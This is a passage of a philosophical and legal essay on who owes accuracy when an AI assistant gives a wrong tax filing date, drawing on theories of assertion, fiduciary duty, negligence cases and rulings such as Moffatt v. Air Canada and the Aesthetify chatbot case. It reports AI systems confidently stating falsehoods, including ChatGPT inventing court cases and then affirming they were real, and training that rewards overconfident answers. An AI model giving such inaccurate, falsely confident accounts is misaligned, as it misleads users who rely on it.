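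The old car example is a good reply to the view that every complaint about an assistant is really a complaint about its provider. A model with outdated tax dates is a bad source even if its provider did all it could. The example is less effective against Franssen, because the owner of an old car still has a reason to take the bus. Vaesen concedes that his arguments may not be decisive and defends talk of norms for artefacts mainly because it helps people make sense of engineering.

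A more serious objection is that the "ought" of function differs from the "ought" that guides an agent's choice, which Bradley calls the deliberative "ought". There is no point in advising a toaster, and being defective gives it no reason to do anything. Thomson thinks her account also covers human beings, who ought to do what they must to avoid being defective as human beings. If she is right, human duties are the same kind of standard, so a functional standard is not a weak substitute for a duty. But people can ask why they should care about being good specimens, much as Oliveira's son could ask why he should care about being a good New Englander.

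At a conference on Thomson's book, Gideon Rosen gave an example in which her "ought" seems to support opposite conclusions. If a car's ignition system is faulty, the warning light ought to be on. In another sense it ought not to be, because the ignition ought not to be faulty. Similarly, an assistant that does not know the filing date ought to admit it, but a good assistant would know the date. An agent choosing what to do needs to know which sense of "ought" matters now, and the idea of a defect does not settle that.

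Unlike toasters, AI assistants respond to advice to some degree. If a provider instructs a model not to state a date as fact unless it is sure, the model's answers will change. This doesn't prove that the model has a duty to follow the instruction, but it makes the question worth asking.

### Whether a model's answers are assertions

The best reason to give the duty to the model is that nobody at the provider sees the woman's question before the model answers it. If anything registers that 30 April is a shaky guess, it is the model's own processing, so only the model can word this answer to show that the date is uncertain.

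Some philosophers would derive the model's duty to be accurate from the rules of assertion, the act of stating that something is so. They disagree about the correct rule, and candidates include asserting only what is true, what one believes, what one has good reason to believe, or what one knows. Whichever rule is correct, it applies to speakers whenever they assert something, even if they have no contract or role that requires it.

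Whether the assistant breaks the rule in the deadline case depends on what the rule requires. Suppose it states without hedging that the deadline is 30 April, though it is only 60% confident, and happens to be right. It has complied with a rule that requires truth but broken one that requires knowledge, because a lucky guess is not knowledge. If it relies on an official page that is two years out of date, it breaks both of those rules, but perhaps not one that requires only good reasons. None of these rules requires it to answer, so, like the rule "if you answer, answer truly", they could give the model a duty not to mislead the woman, but not a duty to supply the date.

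All of this assumes that models make assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, one purpose of chatbots is to inform people. Second, people worry much less about a chatbot's false statements when they have asked for a short story than when they have asked for facts. Third, chatbots defend and explain their statements, try not to contradict themselves, and withdraw statements shown to be wrong, much as people do when they make assertions.

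Other philosophers think that this resemblance is superficial. On H. P. Grice's influential account, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. It is doubtful that a model intends any of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without the right intentions a model's words do not even have literal meaning.

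Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks they have meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. People can still gain knowledge from chatbots this way, which Mallory compares to gaining it from scientific instruments. If so, when the woman learns her deadline from the chatbot, it is more like reading a thermometer than being told by a friend, and she can complain that the chatbot is unreliable but not that it broke its word.

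*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that present-day models are not cooperative speakers and cannot make assertions. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect, and people owe respect to those who show it to them. Almotahari thinks that nobody owes present-day models this kind of respect, so they do not qualify as cooperative speakers.

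The objection with the most direct bearing on duty comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and if the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A model fresh from pretraining merely produces likely text, so its outputs lack that function. The outputs of a model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may have it. But Butlin and Viebahn think that nobody can sanction such a model. As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctions in this sense require three things:

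- People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to this. To show that such sensitivity isn't enough for a chatbot to be sanctioned, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it, because nothing bad has happened to it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for losing credibility to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

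If they are right, the rules of assertion do not apply to the assistant, even for questions it can easily answer, and "ought implies can" is irrelevant. Their condition also captures why blaming an assistant is odd. The assistant loses nothing when a user stops trusting it, though its provider may lose a customer.

The condition is less clearly correct. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still lie to his children about his will. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad, even if it no longer matters much in his case. That reply makes the condition more plausible, but the condition then depends less on sanctions and more on what kind of being the speaker is.

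Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which have some features of asserters or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, answers "zoo!" She is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not fully grasp what she is saying or care about her reputation. On this view, the self-cleaning thermometer example shows only that chatbots fall short of full assertion, since chatbots also have other relevant features, such as a partial grasp of what their words mean.

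Calling current models proto-asserters seems more accurate than saying flatly that they do or do not make assertions, but it does not obviously give them duties. Parents correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but nobody thinks she has violated an obligation. Similarly, people can hold a proto-asserter's answers to the rules of assertion, and developers can correct it, without supposing that it wronged anyone. Children gradually acquire a duty to tell the truth, so the comparison leaves open the possibility that some later system might too.

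### Whether a trained model can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that training rules this out for language models of the present kind. The argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and further training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. In outline, it goes as follows:

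1. A system that responds to norms must treat some acts as impermissible, and not merely as costly.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to do something impermissible, even if going on would score higher.
3. Training on a single score combines accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety, so that more of one can make up for less of another.
4. A model trained in this way therefore never holds back because an answer is impermissible, but only because another answer scores better.

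Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. If the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from their readings, whereas the pilot stops relying on the autopilot because it is not permissible to go on. Sarma also discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. In Sarma's view, ChatGPT produced the confident, helpful-sounding text that its training favoured, which was neither a lie nor a malfunction, and the lawyers were wrong to treat it as a witness.

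The argument is weakest where it moves from how a model is trained to what it can do afterwards. A single score determines how the model changes during training, but it does not follow that the finished model weighs everything on a single scale when it answers a question about tax. Natural selection also favours, roughly speaking, a single quantity, the number of surviving descendants, yet it produced people who regard some acts as out of the question.

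Sarma answers that optimisation determines every internal step of a language model but only part of how people think, and this is the claim that needs proof. Training might produce a model that refuses to state doubtful dates whatever a user offers or threatens, and Sarma would have to show that such a model only imitated responding to a norm. A confidence threshold, which Sarma dismisses as mere optimisation, would protect the woman just as well if it stopped the model from guessing.

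Sarma's account of the training is more persuasive than the claim of impossibility. If people rank confident answers above hesitant ones, training will produce a model that sounds confident when it should not. The paper's practical advice is for companies that deploy models. Sarma urges them to manage the models as instruments rather than rely on their guidance.

### Speaking through a machine

If the model is not itself a speaker, a person or company may be speaking through it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers who have written about chatbots' speech hold the chatbots' owners responsible for it in this way. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says in the shop.

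The comparison works best when an organisation has adopted a system's words in advance, as when a police department uses AI to issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has adopted the words of a general-purpose chatbot in this way. No one at the provider has claimed that tax returns in a small country are due on 30 April, and the provider more or less says in its on-screen warning that it does not vouch for the answer.

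But a company can owe people something without having asserted anything to them. A carmaker, for example, owes its buyers working brakes even if it has said nothing about the brakes. A provider could similarly have duties because it made an assistant that people rely on and chose to offer it to them. Those duties would cover how the provider trains, tests and describes the assistant, and they could apply even if nobody asserted the wrong date.

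### What a provider might owe its users

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a legal duty for providers. They are more concerned with "careless speech" than with obvious hallucinations. Careless speech consists of plausible, confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. They attribute these answers to providers' design choices. Providers measure helpfulness, efficiency and profit as well as truthfulness, and the people who rate answers tend to prefer assertive ones. Providers also advertise their products as knowledgeable while warning users, in easily missed notices, not to trust them.

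Wachter and colleagues found that European Union law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that these mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They therefore looked for a basis in existing and proposed laws on products and online platforms. The European Commission withdrew one of these, the proposed AI Liability Directive, in 2025. They considered a German ruling more promising, in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search box.

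Wachter and colleagues propose a duty under which providers would have to minimise careless speech, bring their models closer to reliable sources and represent a plurality of sources, with the public having a say in how. Despite the paper's title, this duty would not require a model to be right. They accept that nobody could remove every error before release without an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth to check the model against. A provider could therefore meet the duty and its assistant could still give the woman the wrong date.

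The proposal by Wachter and colleagues also seems better suited to protecting the public than to protecting an individual user. The harm that most worries them builds up slowly, as small errors degrade what a society knows, and one person would struggle to show that she had suffered it. They also claim that language models have no internal conception of confidence, which goes too far given the evidence that models can partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Correcting this would strengthen their case against providers, because a provider has less excuse for letting a model sound certain if the model has usable signs of doubt.

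*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives a clearer basis for a duty to individual users by comparing developers to trustees and other legal fiduciaries. A fiduciary exercises judgement over someone else's important interests, has undertaken to act for that person, and must not put its own interests first. Lange argues that developers are in this position when people use an assistant over a long period, because developers control how it behaves and can change it at will, while users cannot inspect its training or tests. Lange thinks developers give the undertaking, without signing anything, by designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user and to invite the user's reliance.

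Lange derives four duties from this relationship, and accuracy is not one of them. Applied to filing dates, they might require the following:

| Duty | What it requires in general | What it might require for filing dates |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting the developer's interests above the user's | Not keeping confident guesses because they bring users back |
| Care | Competent judgement, and finding out what such judgement needs | Measuring how often the dates are wrong |
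| Candour | Telling users material facts they need to protect themselves | Saying that the dates are often wrong, and which kinds |
| Good faith | Using the power to change the system for purposes that fit the relationship | Not removing a search tool that users rely on merely to save money |

The duty of care matters most here because it includes a duty to know. Lange says that a developer that could detect an accumulating pattern of harm but doesn't is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. By the same reasoning, a provider that never tested its assistant on tax questions could not defend itself by saying it didn't expect the errors. If it claimed that better monitoring was infeasible, Lange would require it to submit that claim to independent reviewers who can see its data and cost estimates and are free to publish their findings.

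The argument does not cover everyone. It applies to someone who has used a general-purpose assistant for months and entrusted it with personal information, but much less clearly to someone who opens a chatbot once to ask about a deadline, even though the two women would pay the same fine. It also leaves aside models that people download and run themselves, which the original developer can no longer monitor or correct. The duty to know also has a drawback, which Lange acknowledges, because a developer has to watch its users more closely to detect harms that they cannot see.

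Critics of earlier proposals to treat online companies as fiduciaries doubted that a company could be loyal to users when its business depends on keeping their attention. Lange accepts that many commercial assistants have this conflict built in, and says a developer must remove it, prevent it from influencing decisions or, if it can do neither, stop the activity. This demands a lot of the industry, since most large assistants are commercial. But a provider can be loyal, careful and candid without being infallible, so these duties do not conflict with "ought implies can".

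### What courts and regulators have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot told the man, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. It also saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

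The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not decide that the airline had to be right. If an airline had taken such care and its chatbot had still made a mistake, the same reasoning might have led to a different result.

A German case tested inability as a defence more directly. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. When asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot falsely said yes, then credited them with specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the answers were the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains.

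Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, on the basis of statistical probabilities, that the material behind it contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications, and that the company had no reason to foresee the errors. But after the association complained, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and added a filter to suppress the word. The false answers stopped, and the court treated this as evidence that the company had already had enough control over the chatbot. The "black box" problem, that nobody can trace how the chatbot arrives at a particular answer, did not change the court's view, because the company had chosen to put the chatbot on the website.

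The court's order separates obligation from blame, much as Feldman does. It forbids the company to repeat the false claims, but the company faces a fine of up to €250,000 only for culpable violations. The order may be overturned. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not final as of June 2026, and the court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

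DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That may prove right, but it goes further than the courts' reasons, which were a lack of reasonable care and the company's control over the system. In both cases, the chatbot was also wrong about the company's own business, which the company could easily have checked. A general-purpose assistant answers questions about everything, and no provider can check all its answers in advance.

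In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for the AI-generated summaries it displays above its search results. A publisher and its subsidiary had complained that the summaries associated them with fraud and subscription traps, apparently because the AI had mixed them up with other companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and should be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The court prohibited most of the disputed statements. This was an interim ruling about damage to a company's reputation, so it does not show that a user who relied on a false summary would have won.

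As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision on a company's liability for this kind of misstatement by its chatbot. But California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. A provider therefore cannot shift responsibility to its model, but the law does not require it to guarantee the model's answers.

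The closest thing to an explicit duty of accuracy is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Those responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published preliminary views on how the GDPR applies to ChatGPT. It said companies cannot excuse a failure to comply by claiming that compliance is technically impossible, especially since the GDPR requires them to consider data protection when they design a system. It also said warning users about made-up answers helps with transparency but does not satisfy the principle of accuracy.

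Where the GDPR applies, this principle covers errors like the false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It does not cover a wrong filing date, because that is not information about a person. The GDPR does not protect companies either, so LG München I did not apply it to the two publishers. The court also found that the EU's AI Act did not help them, since it only allows someone in their position to complain to a regulator. Someone fined because of an assistant's mistake would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary rules about contracts, negligence or misleading business practices.

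### Whether the model's inability excuses the provider

The easiest case to judge is one like Aesthetify's, where the chatbot may well have been unable to avoid its false answers but the company could have prevented them. If a provider leaves out a search tool, or never trains its model to express doubt, the model's inability results from the provider's choices. That inability doesn't excuse the provider, just as boarding a plane to Seattle doesn't excuse Vranas's bridegroom.

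The taskforce's remark about technical impossibility can be read as consistent with "ought implies can", even though it seems to go further and reject the principle altogether. A company that cannot process people's data accurately enough can always comply by stopping or not starting, though it may then have no product to sell. Regulators are entitled to decide that some products are not worth having if they cannot meet the rule, but it would be drastic to decide this about every assistant that sometimes gets a birthday wrong.

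Some errors would remain even if the provider used every method now available. In the earlier example, an assistant that abstained whenever it was in doubt still gave 10 wrong dates among 65 answers, and neither it nor its provider could have identified them. But the provider could have learned from testing that about 15% of such answers would be wrong, and it chose to accept that error rate when it released the assistant.

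The bridegroom should not have boarded the plane, but releasing the assistant may have been a good choice, because it gave 55 people the correct date. Whether the model's inability excuses the provider therefore depends on whether the release was reasonable, given how much harm a wrong date does and what the provider told its users. A provider that advertised expert tax help without disclosing the 15% would have a poor excuse, even if no company could have built a more accurate model. It would have a much better one if it had published the figure and urged users to check.

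It also matters whether the error was unavoidable, and a provider has an interest in saying it was. Researchers disagree about how many of its own errors a model could detect, so a provider can cite whichever side suits it. Lange's demand for independent review helps because it requires the provider to show that it could not have done better.

Suppose the review finds that the provider could have done nothing more, and the woman is still one of the ten who got a wrong date. If the provider owed her only reasonable care, it has met its duty and she pays the fine. A legislature could instead make providers pay for all such errors. One argument for this is that a provider can estimate the losses in advance and spread them over all its users, while she can do neither. But the provider might respond by refusing all tax questions, and the 55 people who would have got the right date would then have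 to phone the tax office. The legislature could make the provider pay without claiming that the provider had a duty to give her the right date. As Vranas says of the driver whose cruise control jammed, people can be liable for something they had no obligation to avoid.

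## Where comparisons with human roles fit and fail

Courts sometimes hold people to a standard that they are not yet able to meet. The best-known example in English law is the learner driver, who has to drive as well as an experienced one, and courts have treated junior doctors in much the same way. Perhaps an AI assistant that is asked when tax returns are due should likewise be held to the standard of someone who knows. That depends on why courts set this standard, and on whether their reasons apply to an AI system or only to the company that offers it.

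### The learner driver

Lavinia Weston asked her friend Eric Nettleship for driving lessons. According to Malcomson in *Nettleship v Weston*, Nettleship checked her insurance before he agreed. During one lesson she failed to straighten the wheel after a bend and crashed into a lamp post, and he fractured his knee. When he sued, she argued that the court should make allowance for her inexperience because he had known she was a beginner. In 1971 the Court of Appeal refused and held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, but it halved his damages because he had been partly in control of the car.

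Lord Denning, one of the three judges, first considered what a learner driver owes to people other than her instructor, as the High Court of Australia explained in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Doing her "incompetent best" is no defence in criminal law, and a pedestrian she hits can claim against her as against any other driver. He saw no reason why she should owe her instructor less. He also relied on the fact that Parliament required all drivers to be insured. The insurer would pay only if the driver was liable, so he thought judges should make sure that she was. He accepted that she was not morally at fault.

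Lord Justice Megaw was more worried about certainty. If the standard fell with the driver's experience, courts would have to work out a different one for each driver, and then do the same for other occupations. The University of Cambridge's *Video Three Exploration*, a teaching sheet on the case, mentions his comparisons with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor.

For two decades, Australian courts held learner drivers to a lower standard when the injured person was supervising them. The courts asked how a prudent but inexperienced driver would have driven. The High Court abandoned this test in the case of Jesse McNeilly, a 16-year-old without a learner's permit who swerved around tyre debris on a gravel road and rolled the car. The accident paralysed Paul Imbree, who was supervising him. Four judges in the lower courts had applied the test to the accident and reached four different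 results.

The argument against setting the standard by individual ability applies even more strongly to AI models than to drivers, because models' abilities vary more. A model may know the filing date for employees but not the one for beekeepers. If the standard depended on what a particular model could manage on a particular question, users could not know what to expect and courts could hardly apply it.

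The lack of compulsory insurance for AI assistants doesn't defeat the comparison with drivers, provided that their answers can do enough harm. Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out in the Australian case that compulsory insurance covers a driver's liability but does not create it. He thought it more likely that drivers have to insure themselves because they can injure people. A fine for late filing is minor compared with a spinal injury, but people also ask assistants about medicines, and a wrong answer about those could injure someone.

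The comparison is much weaker on inability itself. Gleeson assumed that McNeilly could drive safely, because he had already done so for a substantial distance. He noted that someone who could not drive safely might be negligent merely in taking the wheel. Learners can also refuse to drive, so the law does not require the impossible of them in Vranas's sense. Gleeson wrote that McNeilly "chose to drive" and took on the legal responsibility that went with it. The provider, not the model, makes the comparable choice when it releases the model and lets it answer questions about tax.

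Negligence law also requires care rather than results, so a competent driver can have an accident without being negligent. For assistants, the learner's case supports a duty to answer as carefully as a competent assistant would, which is less than a duty to be right. Denning was mainly deciding who should bear a loss when he described the required driver as someone who "makes no errors of judgment" and is free from any infirmity, a standard no real driver could meet for long.

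Weston also argued that her instructor had accepted the risk. The case digest *Nettleship v Weston* quotes the court's answer that knowing about a risk is not enough. The instructor would have had to agree, expressly or by implication, to waive any claim. By that reasoning, an on-screen notice that an assistant makes mistakes tells users about the risk, but seeing it does not mean they have agreed to waive any claim.

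In *Hinkson v Holder* (1990), the Divisional Court of Barbados took a different view of an instructor's knowledge. A professional instructor told his pupil that he was not ready for the driving test, but let him take it in the instructor's new van and warned him not to hit anything. The pupil reversed into two poles. The instructor lost his claim for the damage because he had accepted the risk, knowing better than the pupil how badly the pupil drove. With assistants, the user who is harmed usually knows less about the risk than the provider, since the provider has tested the model and the user may have read only a one-line disclaimer.

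Providers that tell users to check every answer treat them a little like supervising drivers. In a 2004 judgment published by The National Archives, an English judge held that someone supervising a learner will in all probability be "in charge" of the car. But the Australian judges observed that supervision has limits, because the learner still operates the vehicle. A user has even less control. She cannot see how the model arrived at its answer, and she asked because she did not know the date.

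Courts do lower the standard for one group, children. The same allowance seems harder to justify for an AI assistant, although it did not choose its limitations either. Children have to grow up among other people, who can usually see how young they are. Nobody has to release an assistant before it is ready, and its fluent answers make its gaps hard to see.

### Doctors and lawyers

Professional codes address the limits of what a practitioner can do. The UK General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, in the edition that took effect in 2024, requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, and to refer patients to another suitably qualified practitioner when this serves the patients' needs. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, the template for most states' rules, requires a lawyer to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a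 case reasonably needs. According to the rule's comments, a lawyer can take a case in an unfamiliar field if she studies the field or works with a lawyer already competent in it.

Neither code requires anyone to know everything. Under each, a practitioner who lacks the necessary skill has other options, such as studying, asking for help or passing the case on. Patients can also sue a practitioner who fails to take such a step. In the High Court of Justice's *Zarb v Odetoyinbo* (2006), a woman claimed that her doctor should have telephoned an orthopaedic surgeon immediately or referred her the same day. Similarly, the woman with the tax return could complain that the assistant stated a doubtful date and never mentioned the tax office, without claiming that it should have known the date.

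Courts make no allowance for a doctor's inexperience. PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, a teaching page from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, explains that the English Court of Appeal rejected a hospital's argument that its staff had done their best given their inexperience. A junior doctor had put a monitoring tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the baby received too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, but the senior doctor missed the mistake. The court found the senior doctor negligent but not the junior one, because asking for help was part of the skill it required of him.

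The judges also said that a hospital may be directly liable if it does not provide doctors who are skilled enough for the treatment it offers. Such a hospital is the closest human parallel to a provider that uses a model to answer tax questions without giving it a search tool. The hospital has this duty whether or not any doctor is at fault, and the provider would likewise have its duty whether or not the model had violated one of its own.

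The comparison with professionals is less helpful when an assistant cannot recognise the limits of its competence. A professional's limits follow her training fairly closely, and a dermatologist knows that she is not a heart surgeon. A model's gaps are scattered, so it may be right about income tax in Germany and wrong, in the same confident tone, about income tax in a small country. Its sense of how likely it is to be wrong is informative but unreliable, and a rule to work within its competence will therefore often fail. The provider can do better by testing the model's tax answers for each country and having it refer users to the tax authority wherever it did badly.

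Even the most competent person cannot avoid some mistakes. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic after disinfectant seeped into it through invisible cracks in its glass container. Doctors did not know at the time of the operations that this could happen, and the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes a warning from the judgment that if hospitals had to pay for everything that goes wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients. An assistant that had to avoid every error could likewise protect itself by refusing to answer.

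According to the judgment, people also correct a weakness once an accident has exposed it. A doctor who used cracked glass after the danger was known would have had no such defence. An outdated filing date may therefore be a misadventure for the first user who receives it, but not for those who receive it months after the provider has heard about the problem.

### The research assistant

An AI assistant is more like a junior research assistant than a surgeon, because nobody hires a junior research assistant for what she already knows. Suppose a professor asks a student to compile the tax deadlines of twenty countries. She is not expected to know them, but she should look each one up, note where she found it, and tell the professor which ones she could not confirm. If she copied a wrong date from a government page that she had no reason to think was outdated, the professor would correct the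 entry and think no worse of her. But if she filled two gaps with guesses and presented them as findings, the professor would have good reason to stop trusting the other eighteen entries.

This division between honest error and concealed doubt is sensible, and it requires little that the helper cannot do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) includes something similar in its ideal of a good AI assistant, which stays aware of its own ignorance. The paper is mainly about ignorance of what the user wants and values, but it would be odd for an assistant to be modest about whether a user prefers an early deadline reminder and overconfident about when the deadline is.

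However, the comparison leaves out the professor, who knows the subject, can spot an implausible date, and takes responsibility for the final table. The woman with the tax return has nobody in that position and uses the answer as it stands, so in her case the assistant is doing the professor's work as well as the student's. The care that is adequate in a student's draft may not be enough for her.

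A professor also learns over several months how far to trust a particular student. She discovers that the student is careful with dates but poor at German, and can usually be trusted when claiming to be sure. A user who asks an AI assistant one question has no such record. Even a regular user may find that the provider has replaced the model, so what the user learned about the old one may no longer apply.

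### Norms of a role that many people share

These comparisons assume that it makes sense to judge an AI system by the norms of a human role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it does, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the normative ideal of an assistant. The usual view is that developers should make models satisfy people's preferences, but preferences change, are often incomplete, and derive from deeper values. Someone who would like to hear a definite date would not, on reflection, want the assistant to invent one.

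They think developers already do this to some extent without describing it that way. The people who rate answers during training usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, meaning how helpful, harmless or truthful it is, rather than which answer they would personally enjoy.

An advantage of this proposal is that a company can't lower the standard with a disclaimer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is, so neither a company nor a single user could settle it. But their proposal gives developers a goal without implying that the assistant itself has a duty, since even a toaster can be good of its kind without having duties.

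*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) shows how the right response depends on the role. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. This looks like a malfunction in a chatbot that screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser. The role also matters for accuracy. A tax law tutor might properly refuse to give a student the filing date so that she has to look it up, but an assistant that did this to a taxpayer would merely be annoying.

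They separate what AI systems are like from what people take them to be like. They assume that present systems have no conscious experience, and they doubt that such systems can take responsibility or be held accountable as people can. But users bring the norms of human relationships with them, either because they believe the system has human qualities or because they find it natural to act as if it did. That is a good reason for a provider to design an assistant that does not abuse the trust people place in human assistants, but a weaker reason to say that the assistant owes users anything.

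Earp and colleagues suggest that users may form different expectations of AI systems than of humans, about which norms apply and how strong those norms are, because AI systems can meet some needs without tiring, making errors or asking for payment. The absence of fatigue is not evidence of accuracy, however, since an assistant that never tires can still give a user the wrong deadline.

Another difficulty is that "assistant" covers several roles. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (Asscher and Musolesi, 2026) points out that the same model translates, writes code, and gives medical and legal advice, each of which has its own ethics. It compares the model to a person who works as both a translator and a doctor and must follow the ethics of each job.

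What counts as accurate also depends on the job. Suppose the woman gives the assistant a leaflet that wrongly says returns are due on 30 April, and asks for a translation. An accurate translation keeps that date, but if she then asks when her return is due, the accurate answer is 31 March. A good human translator who noticed the mistake would probably translate it faithfully and mention the error separately, because the translator also has a general duty not to let someone incur an avoidable fine.

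Philosophers disagree about how such duties rank. Asscher and Musolesi cite Andrew Chesterman, who holds that professional ethics must give way to more general ethics, and Benjamin Freedman, who says that professional morality ranks professional values higher. Others think professional duties are ordinary moral duties applied to a particular job, which is close to Wrenn's view of role duties in general. Asscher and Musolesi do not take sides, but want researchers to find out by experiment which professional ethics a model's answers display. Such experiments could show that a model reliably behaves like a conscientious translator, but not that it has a translator's obligations.

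### What makes it fair to demand so much of people

Several features of human roles make it more reasonable to hold people to duties they cannot meet at a given moment. An AI assistant has some of these features, but its provider has more of them.

| Feature | What it contributes | The assistant | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and licensing | A chance to become competent before people rely on you | Receives training but has no say in it, and holds no licence | Controls the training and tests, usually without needing a licence |
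| The option to leave | A way to avoid failing | Can decline a question but not the job | Can withdraw the product or exclude a subject |
| Insurance and compensation | Payment for the victim without ruin for the person at fault | Has no money | Can pay, insure itself and raise its prices |
| Sensitivity to blame | A reason to take care, and a point to the criticism | May change its answers, but probably has nothing to lose | Can lose money, customers and reputation |
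| Reliance by others | Someone who is worse off if you fail | Has it | Has it, through the assistant |

Training and the option to leave matter because they make what a person could have done earlier relevant to their duty now. A surgeon who cannot perform an operation today could have trained for it or declined the post. This is how people usually explain why Feldman's incompetent teacher still seems to have a duty. A model never had a chance to prepare or refuse, but its provider had many, including the day it decided the product was ready.

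Insurance makes heavy liability bearable, but it is not evidence that anyone had a duty. Imbree's damages came to more than nine and a half million Australian dollars before a deduction for his own carelessness. Gleeson remarked that without insurance, a well-informed McNeilly would not have dared to drive. An AI provider that had to pay for wrong answers would need similar protection.

Being sensitive to blame requires more than improving after negative feedback, since even the self-cleaning thermometer could do that. A company is sensitive to blame at least in the sense that a scandal costs it money and its managers may be ashamed.

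The one feature of these human roles that an AI assistant clearly shares is that people rely on it. In *Tony Weir On The Case*, the legal scholar Tony Weir reduced the judges' various tests for careless statements to whether it was reasonable to rely on the statement in all the circumstances. He thought it unreasonable to rely on a remark at a cocktail party, on someone who claims no expertise, on a recommendation that comes with a waiver of responsibility, or on information that a prudent person would check. Reliance is more reasonable if the speaker knows the listener will rely on the statement, but the listener's gullibility does not make it more reasonable.

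These tests give mixed results in the woman's case. The assistant came with a warning, and a prudent taxpayer would probably check a date if getting it wrong could lead to a fine. But the provider knew that people would rely on such answers and may have advertised the product as an expert. Either way, her reliance explains why she has a complaint, but not whom it is against. The other four features matter more for deciding that, and they point to the provider.

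### What no human adviser does

No human adviser serves millions of people at once, as an AI assistant can, so a single mistake by an assistant can affect far more people. Suppose 10,000 people in each of ten countries ask when their tax returns are due. If they consult separate human advisers who are each wrong one time in ten, about 1,000 people in each country get a wrong date. If they all consult one model that is wrong about one of the ten countries and always gives the same answer, all 10,000 people in that country get a wrong date and nobody else does. The total number of wrong dates is about the same, but the consequences differ because the model's errors are concentrated in one country.

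When a human adviser makes a mistake, a second opinion is useful because another adviser would usually be right, and the disagreement would alert the client. If a model gives her a wrong date and she asks it again, she gets the same date and may take the repetition as confirmation. Rival models may also share the mistake if they learned it from the same web pages.

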